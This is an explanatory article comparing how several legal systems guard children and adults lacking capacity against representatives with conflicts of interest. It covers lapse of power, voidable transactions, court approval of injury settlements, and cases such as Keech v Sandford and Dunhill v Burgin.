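# Safeguards when a representative of a dependent person has a conflict of interest or cannot act

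## Acting for people who cannot supervise their representative

Children, and adults who cannot manage their own affairs, depend on others to spend their money, sign their contracts and agree to their medical treatment. Anyone with legal power to decide or act for such a person is a representative, and the child or adult is the dependent person. Most arrangements for acting on someone's behalf assume that the person can give instructions and end the arrangement if it goes badly, which a dependent person usually cannot do. Legal systems have therefore developed other safeguards for when a representative has a personal stake in a decision or stops acting. A related difficulty now arises with AI agents, software that makes purchases, bookings or payments on behalf of users who may be unable to check it.

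Adults are dependent in this sense when they lack capacity, the legally recognised ability to make a particular decision for oneself. Capacity depends on the decision as well as the person, so someone may be able to choose where to live but unable to weigh up the sale of a house. German law uses a related concept, free will. Dethloff and Leven's *Country report Germany*, which describes the law as of January 2023, explains that free will requires an adult to be able to understand what speaks for and against a step and to act on that assessment. For children, the law mostly relies on age.

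### Who the representatives are

Parents have their power by law and need no court order. If they die or cannot look after the child, a court can appoint a guardian in their place.

For adults, a court often appoints the representative. In the United States, guardianship begins when a court finds that an adult cannot make certain decisions and gives another person or an organisation the power to make them. Terms differ by state, but a "guardian" often decides personal and health matters and a "conservator" financial ones, according to *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment*, a summary from the US National Center on Elder Abuse. In England and Wales, the Court of Protection appoints a deputy for a person who lacks capacity. The deputy may be a relative, a solicitor or a local authority.

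Germany has a single office for adults, the custodian (*rechtlicher Betreuer*), who handles legal affairs but not physical care. A court may appoint a custodian only to the extent that the adult's illness or disability makes it necessary, and the appointment does not in itself limit the adult's legal capacity. The court can also require the custodian's consent for contracts if this is needed to prevent a substantial danger to the adult or the adult's property. Dethloff and Leven describe this as a last resort, which a court may not impose against the adult's free will.

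An adult who still has capacity can use a durable power of attorney to choose a representative, whose authority continues after the adult loses capacity. The representative is called the attorney, whether or not they are a lawyer, and in England the arrangement is called a lasting power of attorney. German courts may not appoint a custodian for matters that an attorney can take care of, so the adult's own choice takes precedence. Since 2023, German law has also allowed spouses to make health care decisions for each other when one of them is unconscious or too ill to decide.

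A trustee holds and manages property for the benefit of other people, the beneficiaries, on terms usually set by the trust's creator. Beneficiaries may be capable adults, but those who are children or lack capacity face the same difficulty as anyone with a guardian. The trustee's power, however, covers only the trust property, not their medical care or where they live.

### How many people live under guardianship

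Nobody has counted the adults under guardianship in the United States. The best figure is 1.3 million cases. *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 2016 estimate from the National Center for State Courts, which was based on varying reports from selected states. The same centre estimated 1.5 million in 2011, and the Associated Press reported 300,000 to 400,000 elderly people in 1987. The drop between 2011 and 2016 is weak evidence that guardianship became rarer, since both numbers are extrapolations. Local courts use different databases and definitions. Some record new filings but not open cases, and some cannot separate adults from minors, as NCEA notes. When Teaster and colleagues surveyed state court administrators, respondents from at least 14 states said they could readily produce a total.

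German figures are somewhat firmer. Dethloff and Leven report 1,276,538 custodianship proceedings for 2015. *Betreuungsbehördenstatistik 2025*, a voluntary survey by the association of German counties (Deutscher Landkreistag), reports 18.92 custodianships per 1,000 adults on 31 December 2025. Its state estimates add up to about 1.3 million, excluding Hamburg, for which it has no figure. 57.3% of the responsible authorities took part. Rates range from 12.70 per 1,000 adults in Baden-Württemberg to 25.67 in Saxony-Anhalt. The federal government told parliament that it has no figures of its own on the share of people under custodianship in each state (Deutscher Bundestag, *Die Perspektive der rechtlichen Betreuung in Deutschland*, 2026).

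On these numbers, Germany has about as many cases as the United States, though its adult population is roughly a quarter the size. The comparison can easily mislead, because a German custodianship leaves the adult's legal capacity in place, whereas Americans under guardianship have lost many of their civil rights.

Court statistics also leave out most representatives whom people choose for themselves. In England and Wales, the register held 10,620,245 powers of attorney in March 2026, against a supervision caseload of 66,486, according to the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). The register counts documents, and one person can have two. Many of the people who signed them still run their own affairs, so the total does not show how many people depend on an attorney, but even a small fraction of it would exceed the number of court appointments.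 The agency supervises court-appointed deputies, but for attorneys it mainly keeps the register and looks into concerns that people raise. Teaster and colleagues report from a review of American press accounts that financial exploitation was more likely to occur through misused powers of attorney, and to be committed by relatives or caregivers who were not guardians. They also point out that press stories are a poor guide to frequency.

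### Loyalty and care

Representatives of these kinds are generally fiduciaries, which means they must by law use their power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit. Their core duties are loyalty, which requires them to act for the dependent person and not for themselves or a third party, and care, which concerns how well they do the job.

Washington State's wording is typical. A conservator owes duties of "prudence and loyalty" under the Washington State Legislature's *Duties of conservator*, and Washington Courts says a guardian owes the highest duty of good faith and care. A trustee must administer the trust solely in the interests of the beneficiaries. *Causes of Action and Remedies Against Fiduciaries*, a practice text on Washington law, defines the standard of care as the skill and diligence that an ordinarily cautious and prudent person would bring to their own affairs.

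A representative can meet the duty of care but fail the duty of loyalty, or the reverse. A son who forgets to insure his mother's house has been careless but not disloyal. If he sells the house to his own company after a thorough valuation, he may have been careful but still have a loyalty problem.

It is less obvious what a loyal representative should aim for. Washington conservators must make the decision they reasonably believe the person would make if able, unless it would use up resources the person needs or otherwise cause unreasonable harm. Germany's 2023 reform went further, removing best interests from the wording of the custodianship law and leaving the adult's wishes and presumed will as the standard. Both approaches respect the dependent person more than a stranger's idea of what is good for them would, but they also make conflicts of interest harder to police. A daughter who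 writes herself a cheque from her father's account can reply that he always helped his children and would have done so again. She may be right, and she is often the best witness to what he wanted.

### Why the ordinary protections fail

A capable person who hires a lawyer or financial adviser has several protections if that adviser has a conflict of interest. The client can be told about the conflict and agree to it, monitor the work, dismiss the adviser, or sue. American rules of legal ethics rely heavily on consent, and a lawyer with a conflict may often continue if each affected client agrees in writing after a proper explanation.

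A dependent person who lacks capacity for a decision generally cannot validly consent to their representative's conflict of interest in it. The person with authority to consent on their behalf is frequently the same representative, who would then be waiving an objection to their own conduct.

For practical reasons, dependent people often cannot monitor their representatives. A guardian may have the power to sell an adult's home and consent to all their medical treatment, and may be paid from the adult's money. Teaster and colleagues observe that adults with cognitive impairments may be unable to recognise when a guardian is failing them. Some victims of abuse are isolated, and others keep quiet because they fear losing the abuser's support. Children depend on their parents in much the same way.

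Dismissing or suing a representative requires legal acts that the dependent person may lack the capacity to perform. An adult can cancel a durable power of attorney while capable, but may be unable to after losing capacity, when the attorney's power matters most. A court-appointed guardian normally stays until the court ends the appointment. To sue, the dependent person needs someone to bring the claim, and the representative may control the records and money needed to pursue it.

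Many adults under guardianship can still say what they want and complain when they do not get it. German law lets an adult state in advance whom the court should or should not appoint, and the court must follow a positive choice unless the person named is unsuitable. Relatives and care staff also notice problems. But these checks depend on someone else acting, and no one knows how often they work. None of the American state experts whom Teaster and colleagues consulted could provide data on how common confirmed abuse by guardians is.

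### Conflict, breach and inability to act

A representative has a conflict of interest when another interest or duty could sway their decisions, whether or not it does. For example, if a woman with dementia is in divorce proceedings with her husband, who is also her guardian, he controls her side of a case in which he is the opposing party. *Guardianship*, a practice text on Colorado law, treats this conflict as inherent in the two roles.

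A breach of duty, by contrast, is something the representative does or fails to do. Teaster and colleagues rank guardians' misconduct by gravity. Crimes such as theft are at the top, alongside a partly overlapping category, abuse confirmed by adult protective services (the state agencies that investigate harm to vulnerable adults). Noncompliance, such as a missing or inaccurate report to the court, ranks lower. A guardian can breach a duty without having a conflict of interest, for instance by filing late because they are disorganised.

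The law has good reason to intervene when a conflict of interest arises, before any breach. Outsiders can usually see that a guardian stands to inherit or is the buyer in a sale, but they can seldom prove why the guardian made a particular decision. By the time a breach is discovered, the money may be gone. Some statutes therefore withdraw the representative's power in listed situations, regardless of motive.

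The people best placed to represent a dependent person tend to have conflicts of interest, so identifying a conflict should not automatically be treated as an accusation. In 2016, about 47% of German custodians were family members, who may share a house with the dependent person or expect to inherit from them. Replacing relatives with professionals would introduce other conflicts, such as those created by fees and caseloads. According to the Deutscher Landkreistag survey, career custodians took on 54.6% of the custodianships that German courts set up in 2025.

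A representative may be unable to act because of death, illness, loss of capacity, absence or legal disqualification. A representative with a conflict of interest, by contrast, can still act, and is usually a danger in only one matter. The husband in the divorce can go on arranging his wife's medical appointments. When a representative dies, all their work stops at once, and the harm comes from decisions that nobody makes. The care home goes unpaid, or an operation waits for a signature. The two problems can be hard to tell apart in practice. An elderly attorney whose memory is failing may keep signing documents for months before anyone realises that the dependent person effectively has no representative.

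### The four legal responses

Legal systems answer these problems with four tools.

| Response | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the power | The representative can no longer validly make the decision. | Useful transactions fall with harmful ones, and someone else has to step in. |
| Court approval | The representative proposes, and a judge must give permission for that one decision. | Fees and delay, for a ruling that may rest largely on the representative's own account. |
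| Substitute representative | Another person acts for one matter or one period. | Payment, and a newcomer who may hardly know the dependent person. |
| Independent reviewer | The representative still decides, while an outsider checks and reports. | Continuing staff time, and a risk that problems surface only after the event. |

An ad litem representative, from the Latin for "for the lawsuit", is a substitute whom a court appoints for a single legal proceeding. The Colorado text suggests one for the divorce, or a successor or a limited guardian.

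Most systems use several of these tools together. Washington's guardianship statute, *Chapter 11.130 RCW* (Washington State Legislature, 2023), provides for emergency conservators, court approval for a list of powers, reports with monitoring, and bonds to secure against losses the conservator causes. In Germany, a court can leave an attorney in place and appoint a monitoring custodian to supervise them. A guardian ad litem can also protect the adult's interests in the proceedings there.

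These safeguards have considerable drawbacks in practice. Investigations by the Office of the Public Guardian took 198 working days on average in 2025 to 2026, against a target of 70, in a year when the number of concerns people raised grew by 17%. Substitutes are also hard to find. In a German government survey in autumn 2025, a large majority of the participating local authorities reported difficulty recruiting custodians, and an earlier survey found that only 12% of professional custodians were under 40, as the government told the Deutscher Bundestag. This shortage particularly affects the first tool, taking the power away from a conflicted guardian, because the dependent person then has nobody to make that decision until a substitute arrives.

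## When a conflict removes the representative's power

A father dies, and his widow and their child inherit equal shares of a house and 200,000 in savings. The mother values the house at 400,000, which makes the estate worth 600,000 and each share 300,000. She takes the house and gives the child the savings plus 100,000 of her own money. If the house is worth 500,000, each share should have been 350,000, and the child has lost 50,000. The child loses half of any amount by which the mother undervalues the house. If the house is worth only 350,000, each share should have been 275,000, and the mother has overpaid by 25,000.

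The representative may have acted honestly, perhaps relying on an old valuation because she wanted the child to keep living in the property. But she set the price and signed for both sides. In some countries, she had no power to sign for the child. In others, the agreement takes effect, but the child's side can have it set aside later.

### Powers that lapse by law

Under Article 403 of droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Civil Code of 10 December 1907* (1907), a deputy for an adult automatically loses power, without a court decision, over any matter in which the deputy's interests conflict with the adult's. The adult protection authority must then appoint a substitute or settle the matter itself, as it must when a deputy is unable to act. Article 306 contains a parallel rule for parents, which would govern the inheritance.

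The mother therefore loses her power over the division as soon as the conflict exists, even before she values the house. Her signature does not bind the child, whether the figure is 400,000 or 500,000, and nobody has to prove the true value or a bad motive. She keeps her other powers, such as choosing a school or consenting to an operation.

The code does not define a conflict of interest. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has treated an abstract risk to the dependent person's interests as enough, so that person does not have to prove actual harm. The harder problem is that the power lapses without any outward sign. The deputy still holds a valid certificate of appointment, and a bank or buyer who reads it has no reason to suspect that the power has lapsed. The authority can appoint a substitute only once it learns of the conflict, usually from the deputy. Cottier and Crevoisier Abdel Aziz,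 in *The Empowerment and Protection of Vulnerable Adults*, report that 90,493 Swiss adults were subject to at least one protection measure in 2022, and that 46% of deputies (whom they call "curators") were not professionals. Some of these lay deputies probably do not know about article 403.

German law also removes the power automatically, but mainly for particular kinds of transaction. Under section 181 of the civil code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, BGB), representatives may not make a contract between themselves and the person they represent, or act for both sides of a contract, unless they have permission. *BGB AT 1* (Lüdde, 2023), a student text, adds that courts treat representatives the same way if they appoint a sub-agent and then contract with that sub-agent. Otherwise, representatives could avoid the ban by having someone else sign for the person they represent.

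Section 1824, which was section 1795 until the 2023 reform, adds a list for custodians. A custodian cannot represent the adult in a transaction with the custodian's own spouse or relatives in the direct line, meaning parents, grandparents, children and grandchildren. Nor can the custodian represent the adult in lawsuits against those people, or in certain dealings with a secured debt that the custodian owes the adult. Section 1629 applies the list to parents. The item on secured debts dates from the original code of 1896. The reform kept it, although the German government had complained in the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Vormundschafts- und Betreuungsrechts* (2020), that the old guardianship law's detailed property rules largely reflected conditions around 1900.

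Section 181 applies to the division of the estate because the mother contracts with herself. The agreement has no effect for the time being. A substitute can approve it, or the child can on reaching adulthood. If neither does, the agreement fails.

Both German sections exempt a transaction that only fulfils an existing obligation. If the mother already owed the child 5,000, she could pay it without involving anyone else. She cannot use this exception for the house, because the child had no existing duty to give up a half share at a price the mother chose. German courts have added a second exception for transactions that bring the dependent person only a legal advantage, such as a gift of cash.

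### Transactions that stand until someone objects

American states that have adopted the uniform guardianship act, a model law for state legislatures, leave the conservator's power in place but allow the transaction to be set aside. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Transaction involving conflict of interest* (2019), a transaction involving the dependent person's estate is voidable if it is affected by a substantial conflict between the conservator's duties and personal interests, unless a court authorised it after notice to the people entitled to receive one. The Maine Legislature's *Transaction involving conflict of interest* (2017) is almost identical but requires a "specific order", so a Maine conservator probably could not rely on a general permission to sell property.

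Both statutes then list the people and businesses whose involvement counts as a substantial conflict: the conservator, anyone the conservator lives with, the conservator's spouse, domestic partner, descendants, siblings, agent and attorney, and any business in which the conservator has a substantial beneficial interest. The drafting is so loose that a literal reading covers every sale "entered into by the conservator", which would make an ordinary sale to a stranger voidable. The sensible reading is that the conservator or a connected person must be on the other side of the deal. Because the definition uses the word "includes", a court can also find a substantial conflict involving someone not on the list.

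If the mother is the child's conservator, the division is voidable whatever the price. But it stands until somebody challenges it, and while the child is young, the mother is the one who would normally do that. If she had obtained a court order first, the agreement would be secure, and the child's protection would depend on whether the judge questioned the figure of 400,000.

English law reaches a similar result through a much older and stricter rule. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of Romford market for a child. When the lease was about to end, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, and the trustee took a new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor, Lord King, ordered him to transfer it to the child and hand over the profits, even though the child could not have obtained the lease. Lord King accepted that this seemed hard on the trustee, but he was concerned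 that trustees would have little reason to press for a renewal on a child's behalf if they could profit from a landlord's refusal.

*Keech* concerned a profit from a third party. Later judges developed a rule that if a trustee buys trust property, a beneficiary can have the sale set aside, however fair the price. The rule does not apply if the trust document permits the purchase, a court approves it in advance, or all the beneficiaries consent with full information. A child cannot give that consent. In *Holder v Holder* (1968), the Court of Appeal upheld a sale to an executor who had done almost nothing in that role, had tried to give it up, and had bought the family farms at a public auction. Judges have generally treated that decision as depending on its unusual facts.

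*Kane v Radley-Kane*, reported in 1999, resembles the example of the house. A widow administering her husband's estate took private company shares, valued at £50,000, in part payment of what the estate owed her. She later sold them for more than £1.1 million. The court held that she had needed either its permission or the other heirs' consent. It did not have to decide whether she had believed the £50,000 valuation.

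The mother would be in the same position if her husband's will had made her sole executor. If he left no will, English law normally requires at least two administrators when a child stands to inherit, and a widow who is one of them may buy the home she was living in. Parliament in effect let the second administrator's signature replace the strict rule.

Void and voidable transactions give the child much the same choice. If the house was worth 500,000, the child can refuse to approve a German division or have an English one set aside. If it was worth 350,000, the child can approve the German division or leave the English one alone, and keep the extra 25,000. But if nobody acts, which is likely when the person affected is dependent, the German division never takes effect, while the American or English one stands.

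For this reason, lapse of power protects a child better than voidability. The advantage shrinks if the mother has already sold the house to a stranger who knew nothing of the conflict. Under German law, a buyer who relied in good faith on the land register generally keeps the property. English law protects an innocent purchaser too, and the American uniform act protects people who deal with a conservator in good faith and for value. The child is left with a claim for money against the mother, which is worth only as much as she can pay.

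### Outward form or motive

Under article 826 of Japan's Civil Code, parents cannot represent their child in an act where their interests conflict with the child's, and must ask the family court to appoint a special representative (Japanese Law Translation's *Civil Code (Part IV and Part V)*). The same applies when a parent represents two children whose interests conflict. Article 860 extends the rule to guardians, except where the court has appointed someone to supervise the guardian. The supervisor then acts for the dependent person (Courts of Japan's leaflet for guardians, *後見人と被後見人の利益が相反する場合*).

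The Kyoto Family Court's guide for applicants, *特別代理人選任*, explains a conflict of interest with the standard example of a mother and child dividing the dead father's estate. If there were two children, each would need a separate representative. The Taiwan Kaohsiung Juvenile and Family Court applied a similar Taiwanese rule when a father and the couple's two children had inherited from his wife, and appointed a different person to represent each child.

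If the parent goes ahead alone, the act is unauthorised and does not bind the child unless the child later ratifies it, according to Ikuno's 1996 article on conflicts between parents and children, *親子間の利益相反行為と法定代理権の濫用*. But going through the court does not guarantee a fair price. Guidance for guardians from the Courts of Japan indicates that the court may ask for changes to a draft that does not secure the dependent person's statutory share. On the mother's figures, the child receives exactly half, so the shortfall appears only if somebody doubts the valuation.

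Most of the disputes have concerned loans and mortgages, where the parent deals with a bank and the conflict is harder to see. The drafters of the code were thinking of parents who contract with their own children, but judges soon extended the rule to deals with outsiders. The Supreme Court of Japan confirmed that the rule covers a parent who borrows money and makes the child jointly liable for the debt. In such a loan, the documents themselves show that the parent gains and the child bears the risk.

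In April 1967 the Supreme Court of Japan held that judges must decide whether a conflict exists by looking outwardly and objectively at the act itself, not at the parent's motive or intention. A father had taken out a loan in the names of his three children and guaranteed it himself. The children argued that the money was for his company. On paper, though, they were the borrowers and he was helping them by guaranteeing their debt, so the court found no conflict.

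The Supreme Court of Korea (2024) stated the same test in a case about dividing jointly owned property, in which a parent had represented two children while all three were defendants. It added that it does not matter whether the parties' interests actually clashed in the end. The objective test favoured the children, and the court overturned the judgment.

Ikuno explains that Japanese judges chose this test because a lender can read a contract but cannot know what a parent privately plans to do with the money. If hidden motives could undo a loan years later, lenders who had behaved properly would suffer, and parents acting for good reasons might find nobody willing to deal with them.

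Ikuno observes that parents can evade the restriction by how they arrange the paperwork. If a father who needs money for his business borrows in his own name and has the child guarantee the debt, that counts as a conflict. It does not count as one if he borrows in the child's name and mortgages the child's land, even if he intends to spend all the money on himself. Ikuno adds that most abuses of a child's property could take a permitted form.

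The courts have softened the test in places. In 1960 the Supreme Court of Japan found no conflict where a mother had mortgaged her child's land for a loan to her husband, the child's stepfather, because she had not acted for her own benefit. Ten years later it did find a conflict where a guardian had given a dependent person's land to the man she lived with as his wife, because the couple shared interests. Ikuno reads the later decision as replacing the earlier one in substance. In other cases judges considered facts that the other party knew, for example that a transfer of the child's land was really a payment of the parent's debt. Ikuno proposes making this the general approach, so that a court would look first at the type of act, and then at any particular facts the other party knew or could have known, which the child would have to prove.

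The form of an act can also show that a representative has no conflict of interest. When one heir renounces an inheritance, the other heirs' shares grow, so a guardian who is a co-heir has a conflict when renouncing on behalf of a dependent person. But the Supreme Court of Japan held that there is no conflict if the guardian renounces their own share first or at the same time, because the guardian then gains nothing. This seems right, and the court did not need to examine what the guardian was thinking.

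In a more troubling case from 1992, a widow mortgaged her child's land to secure a loan to a company run by the child's uncle, who had helped the family after a series of deaths. The mortgage limit was 30 million yen, later raised to 45 million. The institution that took the mortgage knew that the money was for the company and would not benefit the child. The child sued on reaching adulthood. The Supreme Court found no conflict of interest because the mother had gained nothing. It accepted that a parent's abuse of power can make a transaction ineffective if the other party knew or should have known of the abuse. But it limited this to special circumstances, such as where the parent ignored the child's interests and aimed solely to benefit someone else. The lower court had ruled for the child, and the Supreme Court sent the case back to it to consider whether such circumstances existed.

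Ikuno argues that the court put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Since children cannot control how their parents use the power, he would presume abuse whenever a parent's act disadvantages the child, unless the other party shows a good reason for it. His argument is strong on these facts, because the outward test protects lenders from what they cannot know, and this lender knew nearly everything that mattered. Yet even a test of motive and result would not have identified a conflict of interest, since the mother received no benefit. Her loyalty was divided between her child and a relative who had been kind to her, which rules about personal gain do not cover.

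### Harmless deals blocked and harmful ones missed

The German and American lists differ in whom they cover. The table shows which buyers fall within the wording of each list when a representative sells the dependent person's house.

| Buyer | Germany (sections 181 and 1824) | Washington and Maine |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | Covered | Covered |
| Her husband or adult son | Covered | Covered |
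| Her father, who lives elsewhere | Covered | Not on the list |
| Her sister | Not covered | Covered |
| An unmarried partner she lives with | Not covered | Covered |
| A company she half owns but does not run | Not covered | Covered |
| Her closest friend | Not covered | Not on the list |

A sister is surely as likely as a father to get a favourable price, so neither list follows the actual risk very closely. Both systems have a fallback. The American definition is open-ended, and a German family court can withdraw a parent's power for a single matter if the parent's interests conflict considerably with the child's. But both fallbacks depend on somebody noticing the problem and bringing it to a court, a weakness that automatic rules are supposed to avoid.

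Lists also block harmless transactions. If a grandmother in Germany wants to give her grandchild a flat with a tenant in it, the child's mother cannot accept on the child's behalf, because the grandmother is her relative in the direct line. The exception for purely advantageous transactions does not apply, since the child would take on a landlord's duties. A substitute has to accept the gift, even though everyone in the family only wants to make the child richer. The English rule similarly lets a beneficiary undo a trustee's purchase even if the trustee paid more than anyone else would have.

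A general standard such as the Swiss one can cover the friend and the sister. But it leaves representatives uncertain, because they have to judge beforehand whether they have a conflict of interest, and a court may disagree years later. Cautious representatives will ask the authority about trivial matters, while others will not ask because they see no harm in what they are doing, including some who are honestly wrong about the value of a house.

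The acceptable amount of over-blocking depends on its cost. In Japan, an application for a special representative requires an 800 yen revenue stamp for each child and takes about a month, according to the Nagoya Family Court's leaflet (Courts of Japan's *「特別代理人選任」の手続とは*). A professional appointed to the role may cost far more. Suppose the whole process costs 2,000 in the currency of the example, and a substitute would always discover an undervaluation. If one division in 25 hides a loss of 50,000, the rule prevents an average loss of 2,000 per case and breaks even. If substitutes discover only half of the undervaluations, the rule breaks even when two divisions in 25 hide such a loss. With an estate a hundredth of the size, the largest plausible loss would be 500, so the process would always cost more than it saved.

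Nobody knows how often such losses occur, so the choice is partly a guess. For large assets such as houses, though, a strict rule makes more financial sense, because even rare losses outweigh the cost of a substitute. A flexible standard also works only if someone goes to court for the dependent person and argues about the facts. The best arrangement is probably a fixed rule for dealings with the representative and close connections, an exemption for small sums and outright gifts, and a general standard for everything else. German law comes fairly close, although its list of close connections should include siblings and unmarried partners.

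### Conflicts without a transaction

All these rules work best when there is a contract to examine, but in some of the most persistent conflicts, the representative benefits from leaving things as they are. A son who represents his mother and expects to inherit from her has a reason to keep her in a cheap care home, and no document will show him on both sides of a deal. If he lives in her house rent-free, he benefits every month that he does not sell it.

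Fees raise the same difficulty. Suppose a conservator receives 3,000 a year, and after two years the adult recovers well enough to manage alone. If the conservator waits another eight years to tell the court, they collect an extra 24,000. Section 181 does not apply, because the conservator has made no contract with the adult. The uniform act also requires a transaction. Each fee payment might count as one, but the harm comes from the failure to end the appointment. The Swiss wording is broad enough to cover an interest in staying on, but the "relevant matter" would then be the appointment itself, and every paid deputy would have a conflict from the first day.

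English law once avoided the problem by expecting trustees to work unpaid unless the trust document or a court allowed payment. This removed the incentive but discouraged professionals from serving, and since 2000 legislation has allowed many of them to charge reasonable fees. Germany pays professional custodians a monthly flat rate that falls the longer the appointment lasts. The lower rate weakens the incentive to prolong a case without removing it, because the custodian is still paid for each extra month. It also gives a custodian with a full caseload a reason to neglect older cases, which bring in less for the same work.

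The length of appointments has been a particular grievance in Japan, where about 259,000 people were using the adult guardianship system in December 2025. Kyodo's *Japan moves to end lifetime adult guardianship* reports critics' complaints that guardians keep control of daily spending even when families wanted help only with a limited task such as an inheritance. Under the existing law, guardianship ends only if the adult regains decision-making ability. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System* reports that parliament passed a reform in June 2026 that will let people leave the system according to their needs. Under the draft Kyodo described, representatives must report every year, and the family court ends the appointment once the person no longer needs it.

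## Court approval of individual decisions

A representative with a conflict of interest can sometimes make a transaction secure by getting a judge's approval first, as conservators in Washington and Maine can. For a few kinds of decision, the law requires every representative to get court approval, including those with no conflict. Settling an injury claim is a common example.

A settlement permanently ends a child's injury claim, often before anyone knows how the injury will affect the child's adult life. The parent who agrees to it may also have personal reasons to settle. A father who caused a car crash may want to avoid a trial about his driving, and a mother who has given up work to care for her injured son may need money quickly. English rules bar anyone whose interests oppose the child's from acting as litigation friend, the person who conducts the case for the child. But a parent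 can take on the role by signing a certificate that they have no such interest, so the first check relies on the parent's own statement.

### From application to order

Under rule 21.10 of the English Civil Procedure Rules, no settlement of a claim by or against a child, or an adult who lacks capacity to conduct the case, is valid without the court's approval. The rule, set out in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 21*, also covers interim payments. If the parties settle before going to court, they must start a case solely to ask for approval.

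The child's solicitor normally applies on the litigation friend's behalf. The papers must include the proposed terms, how far the defendant admits liability, the medical evidence, details of the accident and the losses, and confirmation that the litigation friend approves. Except in very clear cases, they must also include a legal opinion on whether the settlement is a good one. If the claim covers future losses, the judge must be satisfied that the parties have considered regular payments instead of a lump sum.

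California relies less on a list. California Courts' *Rule 7.950. Petition for approval of compromise of claim or action* (2026) requires the applicant to swear that the petition is true and to disclose fully everything that bears on whether the settlement is reasonable. This duty covers facts that no list would include, such as a parent's friendship with the defendant. Its weakness is that the applicant decides what is relevant. The English legal opinion gives the judge a second view, although it comes from a lawyer on the same side.

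The defendant knows about the application, having agreed to the settlement, but rule 21.10 does not require anyone to notify the child's other relatives. The legal opinion must describe the weak points of the child's case to be useful, and a defendant who had read it could exploit them at trial if the judge refused approval. Judges in England can therefore read the opinion without the defendant seeing it. According to Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, lawyers in Ontario can now seek approval without notifying the other parties, and only the judge sees the complete papers. This probably does the child little harm, because a defendant who has agreed to a settlement has no reason to tell the judge that it is too low.

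The judge has to decide whether the settlement is in the dependent person's best interests, as a judgment published by The National Archives put it when considering a settlement for an injured man, Mr Wagstaff. In practice, the judge compares the offer with what a trial would probably produce, after allowing for the chance of losing. In *Does the court approve?*, Ashton described his hearings as a district judge in about 2000. They needed at least 20 minutes, and he generally insisted on seeing the child as well as the litigation friend. He compared the child's scars with the photographs and asked about mental trauma and whether the family was content. Families usually thought the damages should be higher, but he considered whether the sum matched what a court would award.

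Approval makes the settlement binding. The judge then decides what happens to the money, which is a separate protection, since a parent who negotiates well may still spend it. A child's damages usually go into an account run by the court until the child turns 18, although the judge can release them to the litigation friend to hold for the child. Ashton would release more than £1,000 only to a joint account that needed both parents' signatures. He and his fellow district judges had seen too many people try to spend these funds inappropriately. If an adult who cannot manage money receives £100,000 or more, the litigation friend must normally ask the Court of Protection to appoint a deputy, unless the adult already has a deputy or a suitable attorney.

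### How a judge tested one settlement

In 2018 a taxi hit an 11-year-old boy on a scooter in west London, causing a brain injury. In 2020 his father, acting as his litigation friend, rejected an offer of £1.75 million on his lawyers' advice, because they did not yet know enough about the injury's long-term effects. A year later the two sides agreed on £2.35 million.

In *BSC (A Child) v TGL*, a boy's barrister valued his claim at £3.525 million and took off a third because the boy had not looked before crossing the taxi's lane. The judge, Davison (2022), was not satisfied, because the boy was only 15 and his prognosis was unclear. The case had also settled before either side formally set out its figures, so the judge could not easily tell what the main losses were worth. He also thought a one-third reduction was too much for a child of that age.

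Davison told the parties to prepare a table listing each loss, the sum the boy claimed for it, the defendant's answer with reasons, and the boy's lawyers' confidential estimate of what a court would award. The defendant valued the full claim at roughly £1.9 million, and Davison thought a court would come much closer to that figure than to the barrister's valuation. He used a 20% reduction for illustration.

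| Full value of the claim | Reduction for the boy's fault | What the boy would receive |
|---|---|---|
| £3.525 million (his barrister) | One third | £2.35 million |
| £3.525 million (his barrister) | 20% | £2.82 million |
| About £1.94 million (the defendant) | 20% | About £1.55 million |

If the judge had corrected only the reduction, he would have concluded that the settlement cost the boy £470,000. With both corrections, £2.35 million looked generous, and he approved it. The hearing did not change the sum, but it let the judge compare two opposing valuations instead of relying on one lawyer's optimistic one. A judge who read only the barrister's advice would have struggled to discover that the valuation was too high.

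### Settlements that nobody submits

Ashton reported that insurers often settled very small claims without a judge's approval. They paid a parent or carer directly in return for an indemnity, a promise to cover the insurer if the child later claimed more. The parent had no legal authority to spend the money, but Ashton thought a challenge was unlikely if they spent it in the child's interests.

This shortcut can create a new conflict of interest. Suppose an insurer pays a mother 3,000 for a scar on her son's face, when a court would have awarded 8,000. The settlement does not bind the boy, so he can claim the other 5,000 at 18. But the insurer can then recover that 5,000 from his mother. She therefore has a financial reason not to tell him about the claim, and he may have no other way of finding out.

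The other side can also withdraw from a settlement until the court approves it. In two cases that Lady Hale (2014) discussed in *Dunhill v Burgin*, defendants backed out of agreements over children's claims before a judge had given final approval. The approval rule therefore exposes the child to some risk if the hearing is delayed.

In *Dunhill*, nobody submitted the settlement for approval because nobody realised that it needed approval. A motorcycle hit Joanne Dunhill as she crossed a road in South Yorkshire in June 1999, causing a severe head injury. She sued in 2002, limiting her claim to £50,000. On the day of the trial over who was to blame, in January 2003, one of her witnesses did not arrive. Her barrister negotiated a settlement of £12,500 plus costs. Both barristers signed an order recording the terms and showed it to the judge.

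Her later lawyers valued the claim at more than £2 million if the motorcyclist was fully liable. The defence valued it at around £800,000, and she had settled for less than 2% of that. Both figures somewhat overstate her loss, because the motorcyclist denied liability and she might have recovered only part of her damages, or nothing. Hale still called the settlement a gross undervaluation "on any view".

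The Supreme Court first had to decide whether Dunhill had lacked capacity in 2003. She may have been able to understand an offer of £12,500 for the modest claim her lawyers had drafted, but both sides accepted that she could not have conducted the much larger claim she really had. Hale held that her capacity had to be judged against the larger claim. Otherwise, a person could gain legal capacity by receiving bad advice, because a badly drafted claim would be easier to understand.

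The defendant's second argument, which was harder to answer, relied on ordinary English contract law, under which an agreement with someone who lacks capacity stands unless the other party knew, or ought to have known, of the incapacity. Nobody suggested that this was true of the motorcyclist. Hale accepted that insurers need to know when a claim is over, but held that the approval rule applied regardless of what the other side knew. The judge had seen the order in 2003, but this did not count as approval because he had not examined the settlement. Hale described the rule as an "external check", meant to protect people from their legal advisers as well as from themselves. The court set the settlement aside and sent the claim for trial, almost 15 years after the accident.

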